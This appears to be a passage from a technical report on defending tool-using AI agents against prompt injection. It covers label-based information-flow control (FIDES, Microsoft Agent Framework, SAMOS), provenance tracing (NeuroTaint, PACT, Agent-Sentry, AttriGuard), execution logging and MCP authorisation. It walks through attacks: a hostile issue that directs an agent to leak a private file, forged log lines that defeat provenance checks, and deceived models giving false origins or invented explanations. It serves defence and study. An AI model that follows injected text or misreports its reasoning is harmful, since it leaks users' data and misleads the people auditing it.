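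Hiding the text seems to have caused few of the remaining failures. In a sample of 48 failed runs, only one failed because the planner needed the hidden text. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, a mistake that a better model might avoid.

A user who makes a request such as "do what this email says" gives the email authority over the plan, so an attacker's instruction looks like the ones the user wanted the agent to follow. Better models will not remove this difficulty. On the three ReplanInject tasks of this kind, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the user approved every request.

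## Integrity and confidentiality labels on tool outputs

With information-flow control, a framework can let the model read untrusted text instead of hiding it, and then restrict what the agent may do. The framework labels each tool output for integrity (whether to trust it) and confidentiality (who may read it), and checks the labels before every later call.

### How labels combine

The theory comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on recording what agents do, count it among the foundations of the field. Labels have an order, from less to more restrictive. When a program derives new data from several inputs, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as every input's label:

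ℓ(result) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this rule to agents. For integrity, "untrusted" is more restrictive than "trusted", so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted:

```
reply template: trusted        issue 41: untrusted
draft reply:    trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
```

A confidentiality label can be a level, such as public or secret, or a set of people who may read the data. With sets, a person may read the result only if they may read every input, so the join is the intersection. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not authorised to see the figures, has written to ask about them:

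```
Priya's email: {Alex, Priya}   Marco's email: {Alex, Marco}
draft answer:  {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

The agent is not allowed to send this answer to Marco on its own, even though nobody in the example is an attacker. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply to him.

Most systems keep both kinds of label and combine each separately. The marks that SEP-1913 proposes for MCP results follow the same rule.

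### Two policies for tool calls

Labels have no effect until a policy refers to them. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies, which the framework checks before each call:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the call and its arguments depend on trusted data alone.
- A call that sends data somewhere may run only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data.

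The first policy stops an injected instruction from triggering the call. Under the second, an injected instruction can still trigger the call, but the damage is limited because the agent can only send data to people already entitled to it.

A user may also want to share private data with someone new. If only the first policy applies, they can, because the request comes from a trusted source and the disclosure is presumably intentional. For example, Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel allows any message if the context is trusted. If not, it looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may read its content. Otherwise, it asks the user.

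### How FIDES decides what the model reads

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) around these policies. The context has a single label, the join of the labels of everything in it. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context a model used, so each tool call the model proposes gets the whole context's label. The label of the tool's result is the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read.

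With this rule alone, the context would become untrusted as soon as the agent read an outsider's text. FIDES therefore hides only the data that would make the context's label more restrictive. It stores that data in variables and shows the planner only their names, as in the dual-LLM pattern. If an email's date is trusted but its body is not, the planner sees the date and a variable name in place of the body.

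Arguments that come from variables keep their own labels. A policy for sending a message can therefore require that the decision to send it and the choice of recipient be trusted, but allow the text to come from an untrusted web page.

FIDES can also choose its next step after learning something from the data. Suppose the user asks it to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

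1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted contents in variables.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails request a meeting. The answer must be true or false.
3. FIDES reveals the answer to the planner.
4. If the answer is true, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the details, which go into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

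The answer in step 3 is untrusted because a stranger's email may have determined it. Costa and colleagues handle this by adding the data's type to its label. A true-or-false value carries less information than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text, so a policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false value where it would refuse untrusted text. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but couldn't use a single true-or-false value to instruct the agent to do something else.

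### The guarantee and its assumptions

Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels in this way can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that the agent's tools can read and change. They contain the same public data but may contain different secrets, which is written d₁ =ₗ d₂. Let g be the combined effect on the data of the steps the agent takes. Explicit secrecy requires that

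if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

The same steps must produce the same public data, whatever the secrets are. An agent that copied a password into a public comment would violate this rule, because a different password would produce a different comment.

The property compares runs with the same steps, so it does not cover what the choice of steps reveals. If the agent reads a private file and then decides which of several permitted tools to call, someone who can see the calls may learn something about the file. The property also does not cover side channels, such as the time a call takes. A stronger property called non-interference would cover the choice of steps, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call that might write public data after one that might have read a secret.

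For the guarantee to hold, Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages, system messages, models and tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that attackers cannot observe exchanges with the model. Kolluri and colleagues, whose work builds on FIDES, state that the tools' code must be trustworthy as well. The guarantee therefore does not cover a poisoned tool description or a server that mislabels its results. Even with trustworthy data, a model can misread the user's request and do something harmful.

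The labels must also be correct. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector finds no injection in it. This would let the agent do more, but the guarantee would be no more reliable than the detector.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo's data has no labels, so Costa and colleagues had to add them. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks puts text there. FIDES therefore had labels that fit the attacks exactly, which a developer can't produce without knowing where the next attack will come from.

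The table gives results for GPT-4o. The number of successful attacks excludes cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. The other columns give utility without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
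| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so hiding data in variables was not needed for security in this test. It did help the agent complete more tasks with the policies on. FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with policies, averaged over the four environments. Without policies, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planner could reveal a variable's contents and then act on them.

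Travel was the exception because many of its tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context. The policies therefore did not hurt the ordinary agent's performance, while GPT-4o's difficulty in using variables limited FIDES. Models that reason better have less trouble with variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 points.

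AgentDojo's own checks still counted three successful attacks on FIDES with policies, all in Slack. Costa and colleagues discount such cases for three reasons. In some, AgentDojo counted a call that the policies had blocked. In others, the policies permitted the action, such as a Slack message with no link and no confidential content. The remaining attacks changed the text of an answer but not what the agent did. These exclusions make sense in a test of whether the policies work as designed, but a user who receives a falsified summary has still been deceived.

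Most of FIDES's failures on legitimate tasks were intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policies block payments once the agent has read the file. About 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with 5% of workspace tasks.

One task succeeded when it should not have. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, without reading the subject line, which FIDES had hidden as untrusted. FIDES allowed the password change because the amount was labelled trusted. But anyone who sends the user money chooses both the amount and the subject line, so a stranger could have influenced the decision through the amount, although AgentDojo includes no attack that uses a trusted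 field this way.

### Labels in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft has added a version of FIDES to Agent Framework. It comes with version 1.3.0 and later of the core Python package, according to Microsoft's May 2026 announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation described the feature as experimental and available only in Python, with a .NET version "coming soon". Work on the Python version has continued since the first release, and Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* lists packages that need version 1.26 of the core package for additions to FIDES.

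The framework has two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and three confidentiality levels: public, private and `user_identity`, which covers credentials and personal data. These levels are easier to assign than sets of readers, but labelling Priya's sales figures private cannot show that Alex may see them and Marco may not.

A developer can label a tool's output in two ways. The preferred way is to label each item the tool returns, so that one call can return both trusted and untrusted items. The other is to declare one integrity label, `source_integrity`, for everything the tool returns. If the developer does neither, the output inherits the combined label of the tool's inputs, according to the documentation. This suits a tool that only transforms text, since a summary of an untrusted issue is then also untrusted.

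A sink declares what it accepts. With `accepts_untrusted` set to false, it refuses to run when the context is untrusted. The other setting, `max_allowed_confidentiality`, gives the most sensitive kind of context in which it may run. Two of the triage agent's tools might look like this:

```python
@tool
async def read_issue(number: int) -> list[Content]:
    text = await fetch_issue_text(number)
    label = {"integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public"}
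    return [Content.from_text(text, additional_properties={"security_label": label})]

@tool(additional_properties={"max_allowed_confidentiality": "public"})
async def post_comment(number: int, body: str) -> dict:
    ...
```

Middleware, code that the framework runs before and after every tool call, handles the rest. After a call, it reads the labels on the result and updates the context's label. Before a call, it compares the context's label with what the tool accepts. If they conflict, it blocks the call or, if the developer has chosen this option, asks the user for approval.

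### The triage agent reads a hostile issue

Suppose the triage agent has a fourth tool, which writes files so that the agent can fix typos. The developer has set this tool not to run in an untrusted context. The framework is set to block violations and to let the model read issues directly. A stranger then files issue 41, which looks like a bug report but also contains an instruction to publish a private configuration file, and the model is completely deceived.

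| Proposed call | Decision and rule | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Trusted, public |
| Read issue 41 | Allowed, because the context is still trusted | Untrusted, public |
| Post a comment asking which version the reporter uses | Allowed, because the comment tool accepts a public context and has no integrity rule | Untrusted, public |
| Read the private configuration file | Allowed, because the file-reading tool declares no limit | Untrusted, private |
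| Post the file's contents in a comment | Blocked by `max_allowed_confidentiality="public"` | Untrusted, private |
| Overwrite a build script | Blocked by `accepts_untrusted=False` | Untrusted, private |

The model tried to publish the file's contents, but they never appear in public. Rewording the attack would not change the result, since neither rule depends on the text of the issue. The rule that protects the build script would have blocked that call at any time after the agent read the issue.

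The stranger can still get the agent to read more private files, which enter the context and so reach the model's provider. Before the agent reads its first private file, the stranger can also get it to post any public comment, including a false or insulting one. Microsoft's announcement describes FIDES as refusing to post comments while any untrusted content is in the context, but the code in the same announcement sets only the confidentiality limit. With this configuration, a rule against posting from untrusted contexts would prevent the agent from replying to any issue it had read.

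The documentation is also unclear about whether an untrusted context stops the agent from reading the private file. The `allow_untrusted_tools` option lists tools that may run even when the context is untrusted. In Microsoft's example, the list includes the tool for reading issues but not the one for reading files, yet in the walk-through the framework still lets the agent read the file. Developers should check how their installed version behaves. The framework also has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, and developers can use the audit log to see which calls it would have stopped.

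### Data that nobody labelled

According to the documentation, the output of a tool that declares no labels is "untrusted" and "public" by default. The integrity default, "untrusted", is cautious. If a developer forgets to label a tool that fetches web pages, the agent loses access to sinks that reject untrusted contexts, and the developer will probably notice.

The confidentiality default has the opposite effect. If the developer forgets to label the output of the file-reading tool, the private configuration file enters the context as public data, and the context's label remains (untrusted, public). When the model proposes posting the file's contents, the comment tool accepts the call. The attack succeeds even though every check works correctly, and it leaves no entry in the audit log, which records only blocked calls and requests for approval.

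A developer can change the default to private. Calling any unlabeled tool would then prevent the agent from posting comments for the rest of the run, so forgetting a label would cause an obvious failure instead of a leak. However, someone would have to mark every source of public data as public. Developers also have to declare a confidentiality limit for each sink, because the framework can't enforce a limit they haven't declared.

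Microsoft's descriptions of the integrity default also conflict. In the May announcement, Microsoft says that a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, and asks users whether a stricter default would be better. The documentation lists the stricter default as an option, but it also describes the fallback in which output inherits the labels of the inputs. Under that fallback, an unlabelled tool that fetches an issue by number could return a stranger's text as trusted because the number was trusted. Developers can avoid relying on the default by setting `source_integrity` explicitly on every tool that brings in outside data.

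### Why one issue restricts the rest of a run

In the walk-through, the context never became less restricted. As with the session marks proposed for MCP, each restriction lasts for the rest of the run, even for calls that don't use the restricted data.

In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, this removed most of the ordinary agent's utility with no attacker present. Some restrictions were also unnecessary. In one task, FIDES fetched a list of channels that it did not need, and the list made its context untrusted.

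Microsoft is considering relaxing the rule by applying labels to individual messages or by letting labels expire when the framework shortens the context. For now, a developer can limit the problem by starting a new run for each issue, so that a private file needed for one reply does not block the next. This works for triage because most issues have little to do with each other, but not for a task that must combine several issues.

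Agent Framework also hides text behind references by default, as in the dual-LLM pattern. The main model then never reads the attacker's instruction in issue 41, and the policies still apply if the model proposes a dangerous call for another reason.

References have limits too:

- The default setting hides untrusted data, not private data. If the agent needs a trusted private file, the contents enter the main context and public comments are blocked as before.
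- The main model can ask to see the text behind a reference, and the framework always permits the request. Revealing untrusted text makes the context untrusted.
- The developer has to choose a quarantined model. Without one, the framework returns placeholder answers, so an agent with default settings cannot summarise the issues hidden from it.
- The quarantined model answers one request at a time and cannot hold a longer exchange.

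### Enforcing labels at a gateway

All of this requires someone to label the data, which can be a lot of work. Microsoft's experimental gateway, for example, adds labels to existing MCP servers, but for each tool a developer must describe the structure of the output, write a function that passes labels from the tool's arguments to its results, and choose or write a policy.

In his Brown University master's thesis, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, Ntousakis (2026) argues that such detailed labelling is hard to scale. His system, SAMOS, labels tools instead of data. Each tool has one confidentiality label for what it reads and another for where it writes. The tool's developer or an administrator sets each label to high or low.

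SAMOS runs in a gateway between the MCP host and its servers. The user lists the gateway in the host's configuration in place of the servers, and every MCP call then passes through it. The gateway keeps a confidentiality label for the session and updates it after each call. The agent's planner needs no changes, whereas FIDES changes the planner's input. However, the gateway would not check calls to tools built into the host, because those calls don't pass through it.

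Ntousakis tested SAMOS on the attack that Invariant Labs had demonstrated against GitHub's MCP server. The session started with a low label and kept it when the agent listed the issues in a public repository, one of which contained the attacker's instructions. When the agent tried to read a private repository, SAMOS blocked the call because the session was labeled low and the repository was labeled high.

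FIDES in Agent Framework would have allowed this read and blocked the later attempt to publish the data. SAMOS blocks the read itself, which keeps the private data away from the model. But the triage agent could never consult a private file while handling a public issue, even if it only needed the file to write a private note for the maintainer. SAMOS also has no integrity labels, so it cannot stop an issue from making the agent vandalise the public repository where the issue was filed.

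The test also revealed a difficulty with assigning labels to tools. GitHub's file-reading tool works on both public and private repositories, so neither a high nor a low label is always correct. Ntousakis suggests two solutions. The tool could report the sensitivity of each repository it reads, which amounts to labelling the data rather than the tool. Or the server could offer separate tools for public and private files, which would complicate the server and require the planner to choose the right one.

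SAMOS tools can also declare which capabilities they need, such as access to the network, particular directories or particular programs. A policy could let data pass from a high tool to a low one only if the low tool has no access to files or the network. An administrator could use the declarations to restrict a server's container, so that a tool for adding numbers would have no network connection. Restricting the container protects against some dishonest servers, but SAMOS otherwise assumes that tools behave as their labels describe.

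Ntousakis reports that SAMOS blocked the attack and preserved the server's original functions. The evaluation consists of this one case and includes no benchmark for attack success or utility. It shows that a gateway with only two confidentiality levels can stop a known leak, but it doesn't measure how many legitimate tasks the same rules would block.

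## Tracing which source influenced a tool call

With labels on the context, everything the agent has read counts as a possible influence on its next call. That is a safe basis for blocking calls, but it gives a maintainer little help in finding which of 40 issues led the triage agent to open a private file. Several systems published in 2026 try to trace a call to the specific text that influenced it.

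### How a model breaks the trail

Taint tracking follows untrusted data through an ordinary program by marking it on entry and passing the mark to anything computed from it. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that such trackers depend on exact memory locations and predictable steps, and a language model has neither. The trail can break in three ways, each of which could happen in the triage agent:

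- **Rewriting.** A stranger reports a fault in German, and the agent posts an English summary. The summary repeats the stranger's claims, but the two texts may not have a single word in common.
- **Hidden influence.** An issue describes a small fault as an emergency, and the model calls a tool that alerts the engineer on duty. The only argument is the engineer's name, which comes from the developer's instructions. The issue caused the call, but none of its text appears there.
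- **Storage.** The agent saves a note about an issue, and another run reads the note a week later and acts on it. The log of the second run does not mention the issue.

In an ordinary program, the second case would involve a visible branch, such as an `if` statement that tests whether the report is urgent, but the model's equivalent is somewhere in its weights.

### How NeuroTaint reconstructs a run

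Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to audit an agent's runs after they finish. The developer lists the sources, which are tools whose output an attacker might have written, and the sinks. NeuroTaint then works as follows:

1. During the run, it records every tool call in a graph, with the arguments and the result. Each result from a source gets a label that identifies the call it came from.
2. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels too. It restores them when a later run retrieves the text.
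3. For each call to a sink, it uses the graph to find every source whose output could have reached that call.
4. It compares the text from those sources with the call's arguments.
5. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the call without the source.

The comparison in step 4 consists of up to four tests, starting with the cheapest:

- **A planted code.** NeuroTaint adds a random code to each source's output during the run and looks for it in the arguments. This test cannot be applied to old logs.
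- **Shared wording.** It finds the longest sequence of text that occurs in both places in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match.
- **Similar meaning.** An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A cosine similarity of at least 0.60 between the vectors counts as a match, or 0.85 if the text came from memory.
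- **Similar meaning in one passage.** NeuroTaint repeats the previous test on a few sentences of the source at a time, because one hostile paragraph barely changes the vector for a long page.

The third test is meant to catch rewriting, but the embedding model that Cai and colleagues chose works mainly in English, so it might not connect the German issue with its English summary.

Step 5 checks for hidden influence. NeuroTaint gives the language model judge the original context and a copy that replaces the source's output with a neutral result, such as a search that found nothing. If the judge predicts that the agent would not have made the call given the copy, NeuroTaint reports a link between the source and the call. It does not rerun the agent to test this prediction.

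The judge considers one source at a time, which could be a weakness. If two issues both describe the same fault as an emergency, the agent might alert the engineer after reading either one. Removing only one issue would then make no difference, and the judge could conclude that neither influenced the alert.

### NeuroTaint's accuracy and errors

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labels these links, so they wrote TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from a source is supposed to reach or influence a sink. In the other half, the agent uses a source and a sink with no link between them. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini. A scenario counted as detected only if NeuroTaint reported a link in at least three of five runs.

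NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 links, a recall of 93.5%. It also raised 16 false alarms, so its precision, the share of reported links that were real, was 92.1%.

| Evidence needed to find the link | Scenarios | Links found |
|---|---|---|
| The planted code | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Similar meaning in one passage | 15 | 15 |
| The judge's prediction | 40 | 37 |

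The ten misses in the third row mostly involved text that the agent had rewritten several times, leaving too little of the original meaning to match. In the three that the judge missed, the source had redirected the call but left little trace in the call's arguments. Most of the false alarms occurred when the output was on the same topic as the source, or when the model could already have known the information.

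The false-alarm count may be too low. Cai and colleagues used a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what they call safe-control policies. If these are the policies for scenarios without a link, NeuroTaint had an advantage in the test that it would not have in practice, where nobody knows in advance which runs are safe.

FIDES did far worse on TaintBench, with a precision of 50.5% and a recall of 54.0%. Since half the scenarios contain a link, that precision is about what guessing would achieve. But FIDES is meant to stop dangerous calls, and it can do so without knowing whether a particular sentence influenced them. The tested version also reported nothing for four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests a problem with how it was connected to them.

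NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent. Some of the links counted as missed never occurred, because TaintBench labels a scenario by what is supposed to happen, and a stronger model often ignores the hostile text.

A link between a source and a tool call is also not necessarily harmful. Cai and colleagues had a second model review the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged and decide which flows to block as unsafe. With Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, no false alarms remained, and the two steps together caught 89.5% of the 200 positive scenarios. The audit itself takes only about a quarter of a second per run, but it happens too late to stop a call.

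### Checking the origin of each argument

To block a tool call before it runs, a system can check where each argument came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. The "granularity mismatch" arises when a rule accepts or rejects the whole call based on the page's influence, which either blocks the user's task or lets the page determine the recipient.

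Their system, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector (which picks an object) or control (which changes how the tool behaves). Each role has a minimum level of trust and may exclude certain sources. PACT records the sources and trust level of every value. As in other label systems, a value made from several others keeps all their sources and the lowest of their trust levels. Before each call, PACT checks every argument against the requirements of its role:

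| Argument | Role | Origin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Target | The user's request | Allow |
| Body | Content | The web page | Allow |
| Recipient | Target | The web page | Block |

On 17 small test cases with the correct origins supplied, PACT made no mistakes. Fan and colleagues' versions of CaMeL and FIDES blocked legitimate calls, and their version of FIDES also missed attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the originals because these versions reimplemented only each system's basic mechanism. The original CaMeL gives its policies separate tags for each argument, and the original FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text in the message body.

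In practice, PACT has to work out the roles and origins itself. It assigns roles from the tool's schema and descriptions. To identify origins, it looks for exact matches, applies a set of rules and asks a language model about the remaining arguments. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly.

Fan and colleagues also ran PACT on AgentDojo. With the three strongest of five models, it completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of tasks, and no attack succeeded. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed only 28.9% to 30.9% of tasks. The evidence is clearer for utility than for security, because the test used only 27 attacks and only one to three of them succeeded against each of the same models without a defence.

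In a controlled test, removing roles from PACT reduced utility from 100% to 40%. When PACT stopped carrying origins from one step to the next, utility did not change but security fell from 100% to 80%, because untrusted text could pass through an intermediate tool call and lose the record of where it came from.

PACT does not cover hidden influence on the choice of tool. In the emergency example, the engineer's name comes from the developer, so the call to alert the engineer would pass every check. Harmful text in the body of a message would also pass, because untrusted text is allowed there.

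### Learning what normal calls look like

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) also tracks the origin of each argument, but it learns most of its rules from earlier runs. It adds fields to each tool's schema where the model must record where an argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these fields before the tool runs.

A deceived model may report a false origin, so Agent-Sentry checks whether a value that the model attributes to a trusted source appears there, and whether it also appears in untrusted text. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these checks reduce but do not eliminate dependence on the model's own reports.

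Each proposed action then goes through up to three checks:

1. A classifier looks at the origins of the arguments and the calls that came before. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. One version is a machine-learning model with 17 inputs, and another combines 11 hand-written tests.
2. For ambiguous calls, Agent-Sentry looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call only if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources.
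3. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the call with the user's request.

The developers tested Agent-Sentry on their own benchmark of 5,380 runs and on runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The table gives the share of legitimate runs Agent-Sentry allowed, followed by the share of successful attacks it blocked.

| Runs used to fit the rules | Runs used to test them | Machine-learning version | Hand-written version |
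|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark | Other runs from the same benchmark | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| Mainly AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from the same benchmarks | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | – | 95.1% / 94.3% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last row, where every test case had already been used to develop the rules. The second row is a better guide to what a developer might expect with a new kind of task. In many AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, every important detail comes from an outside document, so a legitimate call has the same pattern of origins as an attack. In the GitHub environment, which is closest to the triage agent, the two versions allowed only 53.9% and 61.5% of legitimate runs in the second row's test.

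These figures also can't be compared with PACT's utility, because Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded runs and counted how many Agent-Sentry would have allowed, whereas PACT's agent had to complete the tasks.

Agent-Sentry can catch some attacks that PACT cannot, because its classifier uses the order of calls and its judge reads the user's request. However, the hand-written version allows any call that matches none of its rules, so an attack with an unfamiliar pattern may get through. The judge would also not reliably detect Sequeira and Iqbal's example of a forged invoice that looks real except for the account number.

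### What an execution log has to record

All of these methods depend on a record of the run. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of such records, distinguish them by how they came to exist. The differences matter when someone uses a log to explain a call:

| Kind of record | Example from the triage agent | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented: the framework writes it as events happen | The agent read issue 41 and then a private file | Both calls happened, in that order |
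| Declared: the model reports it | The model states that the maintainer asked for the file | The model made this statement |
| Inferred: someone works it out later | Without issue 41, the agent does not open the file | The issue probably influenced the call |

A more detailed log does not turn the first kind of record into the third. Recording every token would show exactly what the model received and wrote, but not which part of the input made the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and spending the remaining effort on the ability to replay runs. For the triage agent, a useful log would include:

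- each message and its role, with the version of the model and its settings
- each tool call, with its full arguments, its result and the server that returned it
- each memory entry the agent writes or reads, with its source and version
- the labels on each value, and every decision to allow, block or approve a call
- the state of the data before each change, so that someone can undo or replay it

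Omitting arguments from a log can make an incident very hard to investigate. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research assistant that produced a false report after someone poisoned its document collection. The log recorded the assistant's plan and the web pages it had read, but not which function had loaded the poisoned document. Analysis of the source code left 1,518 possible calls. The paper's tool, Origin, groups the code by the kind of source it handles, and it narrowed each of eight incidents to one call. It works only for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, which excludes agents like the triage agent. Even after finding the right call, an investigator needs its logged arguments to know which file to remove.

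When a call goes to another server, the host and the server each keep their own log, and someone has to match the entries. The July 2026 version of MCP specifies how to do this with identifiers from OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a message can carry three keys in its `_meta` field: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The first is the most important for matching logs:

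```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e09ab52d44f8e9a3b6d20c5f81e47-3fa9c1d27be04568-01"
}
```

The long number identifies the whole trace, which could cover one run of the agent. The shorter one identifies the step that made the request. If the issue server passes both identifiers to a database, an investigator can find all three programs' records of the same request. The other two keys carry data for particular monitoring products and any other values the developer adds. The identifiers are especially useful now that MCP no longer has sessions to group requests.

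A trace identifier connects events but doesn't show whether one influenced another. If the agent reads issue 41 and then a private file, both calls can have the same trace identifier whether or not the issue prompted the agent to read the file.

The record can also be false. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that planting one line in the right format defeated a provenance check for 94% to 99% of the transfers it would otherwise have flagged. These attacks failed when the check accepted a result as evidence only if it answered a call that the agent had actually made. Someone with access to the log could also change it, and Wang and colleagues found that none of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed reported protecting against this.

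### Testing why the model made a call

A model's stated reasoning is only its own account of why it made a call. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that a model under an attacker's influence can invent a harmless explanation. A better test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the model still makes the call.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes how to do this for a failed run. The program restores the environment to the point just before a chosen step by repeating all earlier actions and checking that every result matches the original. It then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. Since a model can behave differently each time, the program also repeats the original action from the same point as a control. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the old one, the change improved the success rate by 60 percentage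 points, though five runs of each can give only a rough estimate.

Testing steps in combination can reveal causes that testing them one at a time would miss. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case where two steps were equally responsible, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. The method could also be applied to two issues that make the same false claim.

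AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, uses a similar test to block calls during a run. Whenever the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard runs the model again with the same history but rewrites the outside text to weaken any commands while keeping its information. If the model no longer proposes roughly the same call, AttriGuard treats the original call as the product of an injection. Keeping the history fixed matters because two independent runs could diverge for harmless reasons.

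No standard attack succeeded against AttriGuard in tests with four models and two benchmarks. It reduced utility by about three percentage points and doubled the number of tokens used. Attackers who knew how it worked and could keep revising their text succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences in that test.

A reliable test of influence still doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate. When the maintainer asks the triage agent to deal with new issues, almost every tool call should depend on the contents of those issues. For this reason, He and colleagues exclude tasks in which the user hands a decision entirely to outside text, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

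## Authorising a client's connection to a tool server

Someone with a record of the agent's run may be able to trace a tool call to the text that prompted it, but the tool server has no such record. The server decides whether to carry out the call by checking the credential the client sends with it. MCP's standard way of issuing that credential is OAuth.

### The parties to a connection

OAuth lets people give a program limited access to their account without giving it their password. The program gets an access token and sends it with each request. The *Authorization* page of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification assigns the OAuth roles as follows.

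| OAuth role | In MCP | In the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resource server, which accepts tokens and gives access | The MCP server | The issue server |
| Client, which requests access | The MCP client | The client that the agent's host created for the issue server |
| Authorisation server, which logs the user in and issues tokens | A service that the server's operator or another company runs | The company's login service |
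| Resource owner, who grants access | Usually the user | The maintainer |

The maintainer enters a password only on the login service's own page, so neither the agent nor the issue server receives it.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that support it over HTTP should follow the OAuth scheme. Local servers that use the stdio transport should instead take credentials from their environment, such as from a variable the user sets before starting the program. The steps below therefore apply only to HTTP connections.

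### Finding the authorisation server

The client first sends the issue server a request without a token. The server refuses it and indicates where to find out more:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://issues.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="issues:read"
```

The client fetches the document at that address, which lists the authorisation servers that the issue server accepts. If the refusal doesn't include an address, the client tries standard locations on the same site. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, says the agent should never have to guess where to request permission, or be tricked into requesting it in the wrong place.

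In this case the list names only the company's login service, and the client fetches that service's own description:

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://login.example.com",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.example.com/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.example.com/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
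}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the `issuer` in an authorisation server's metadata document to be identical to the identifier that the client used to build the document's address. If a document at attacker.example names honest.example as its issuer, the client must reject it. This stops one authorisation server from posing as another, but a dishonest tool server can still choose a dishonest authorisation server that describes itself accurately and passes the check.

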